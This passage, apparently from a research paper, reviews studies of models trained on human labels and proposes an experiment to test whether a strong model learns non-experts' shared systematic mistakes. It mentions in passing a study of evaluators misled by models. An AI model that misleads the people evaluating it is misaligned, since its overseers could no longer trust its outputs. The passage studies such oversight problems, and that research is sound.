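- Ye and colleagues trained a model on the work of people short of time, but they scored only the overall quality of its replies, which doesn't show which of those people's mistakes it learned.
- In their study of coherent labels, Wen and colleagues trained models on human verdicts about Alpaca replies, but their test relied on human verdicts too, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that most people make.
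- In their study of misled evaluators, Wen and colleagues had known answers and a reward model trained on people's judgements, but without the story, that model didn't necessarily make the mistakes those people would make.

A fuller test could borrow the comparison that Goel and colleagues made between models. Several non-experts would label each problem and state their confidence. Researchers would train one copy of a strong model on these labels, another on correct labels, and a third on labels with the same number of mistakes placed at random. They could look at problems that the copy trained on correct labels gets right and most of the people confidently get wrong. If the copy trained on human labels gave the people's wrong answer on these problems much more often than the copy trained on random mistakes, it would have learned their shared mistakes.
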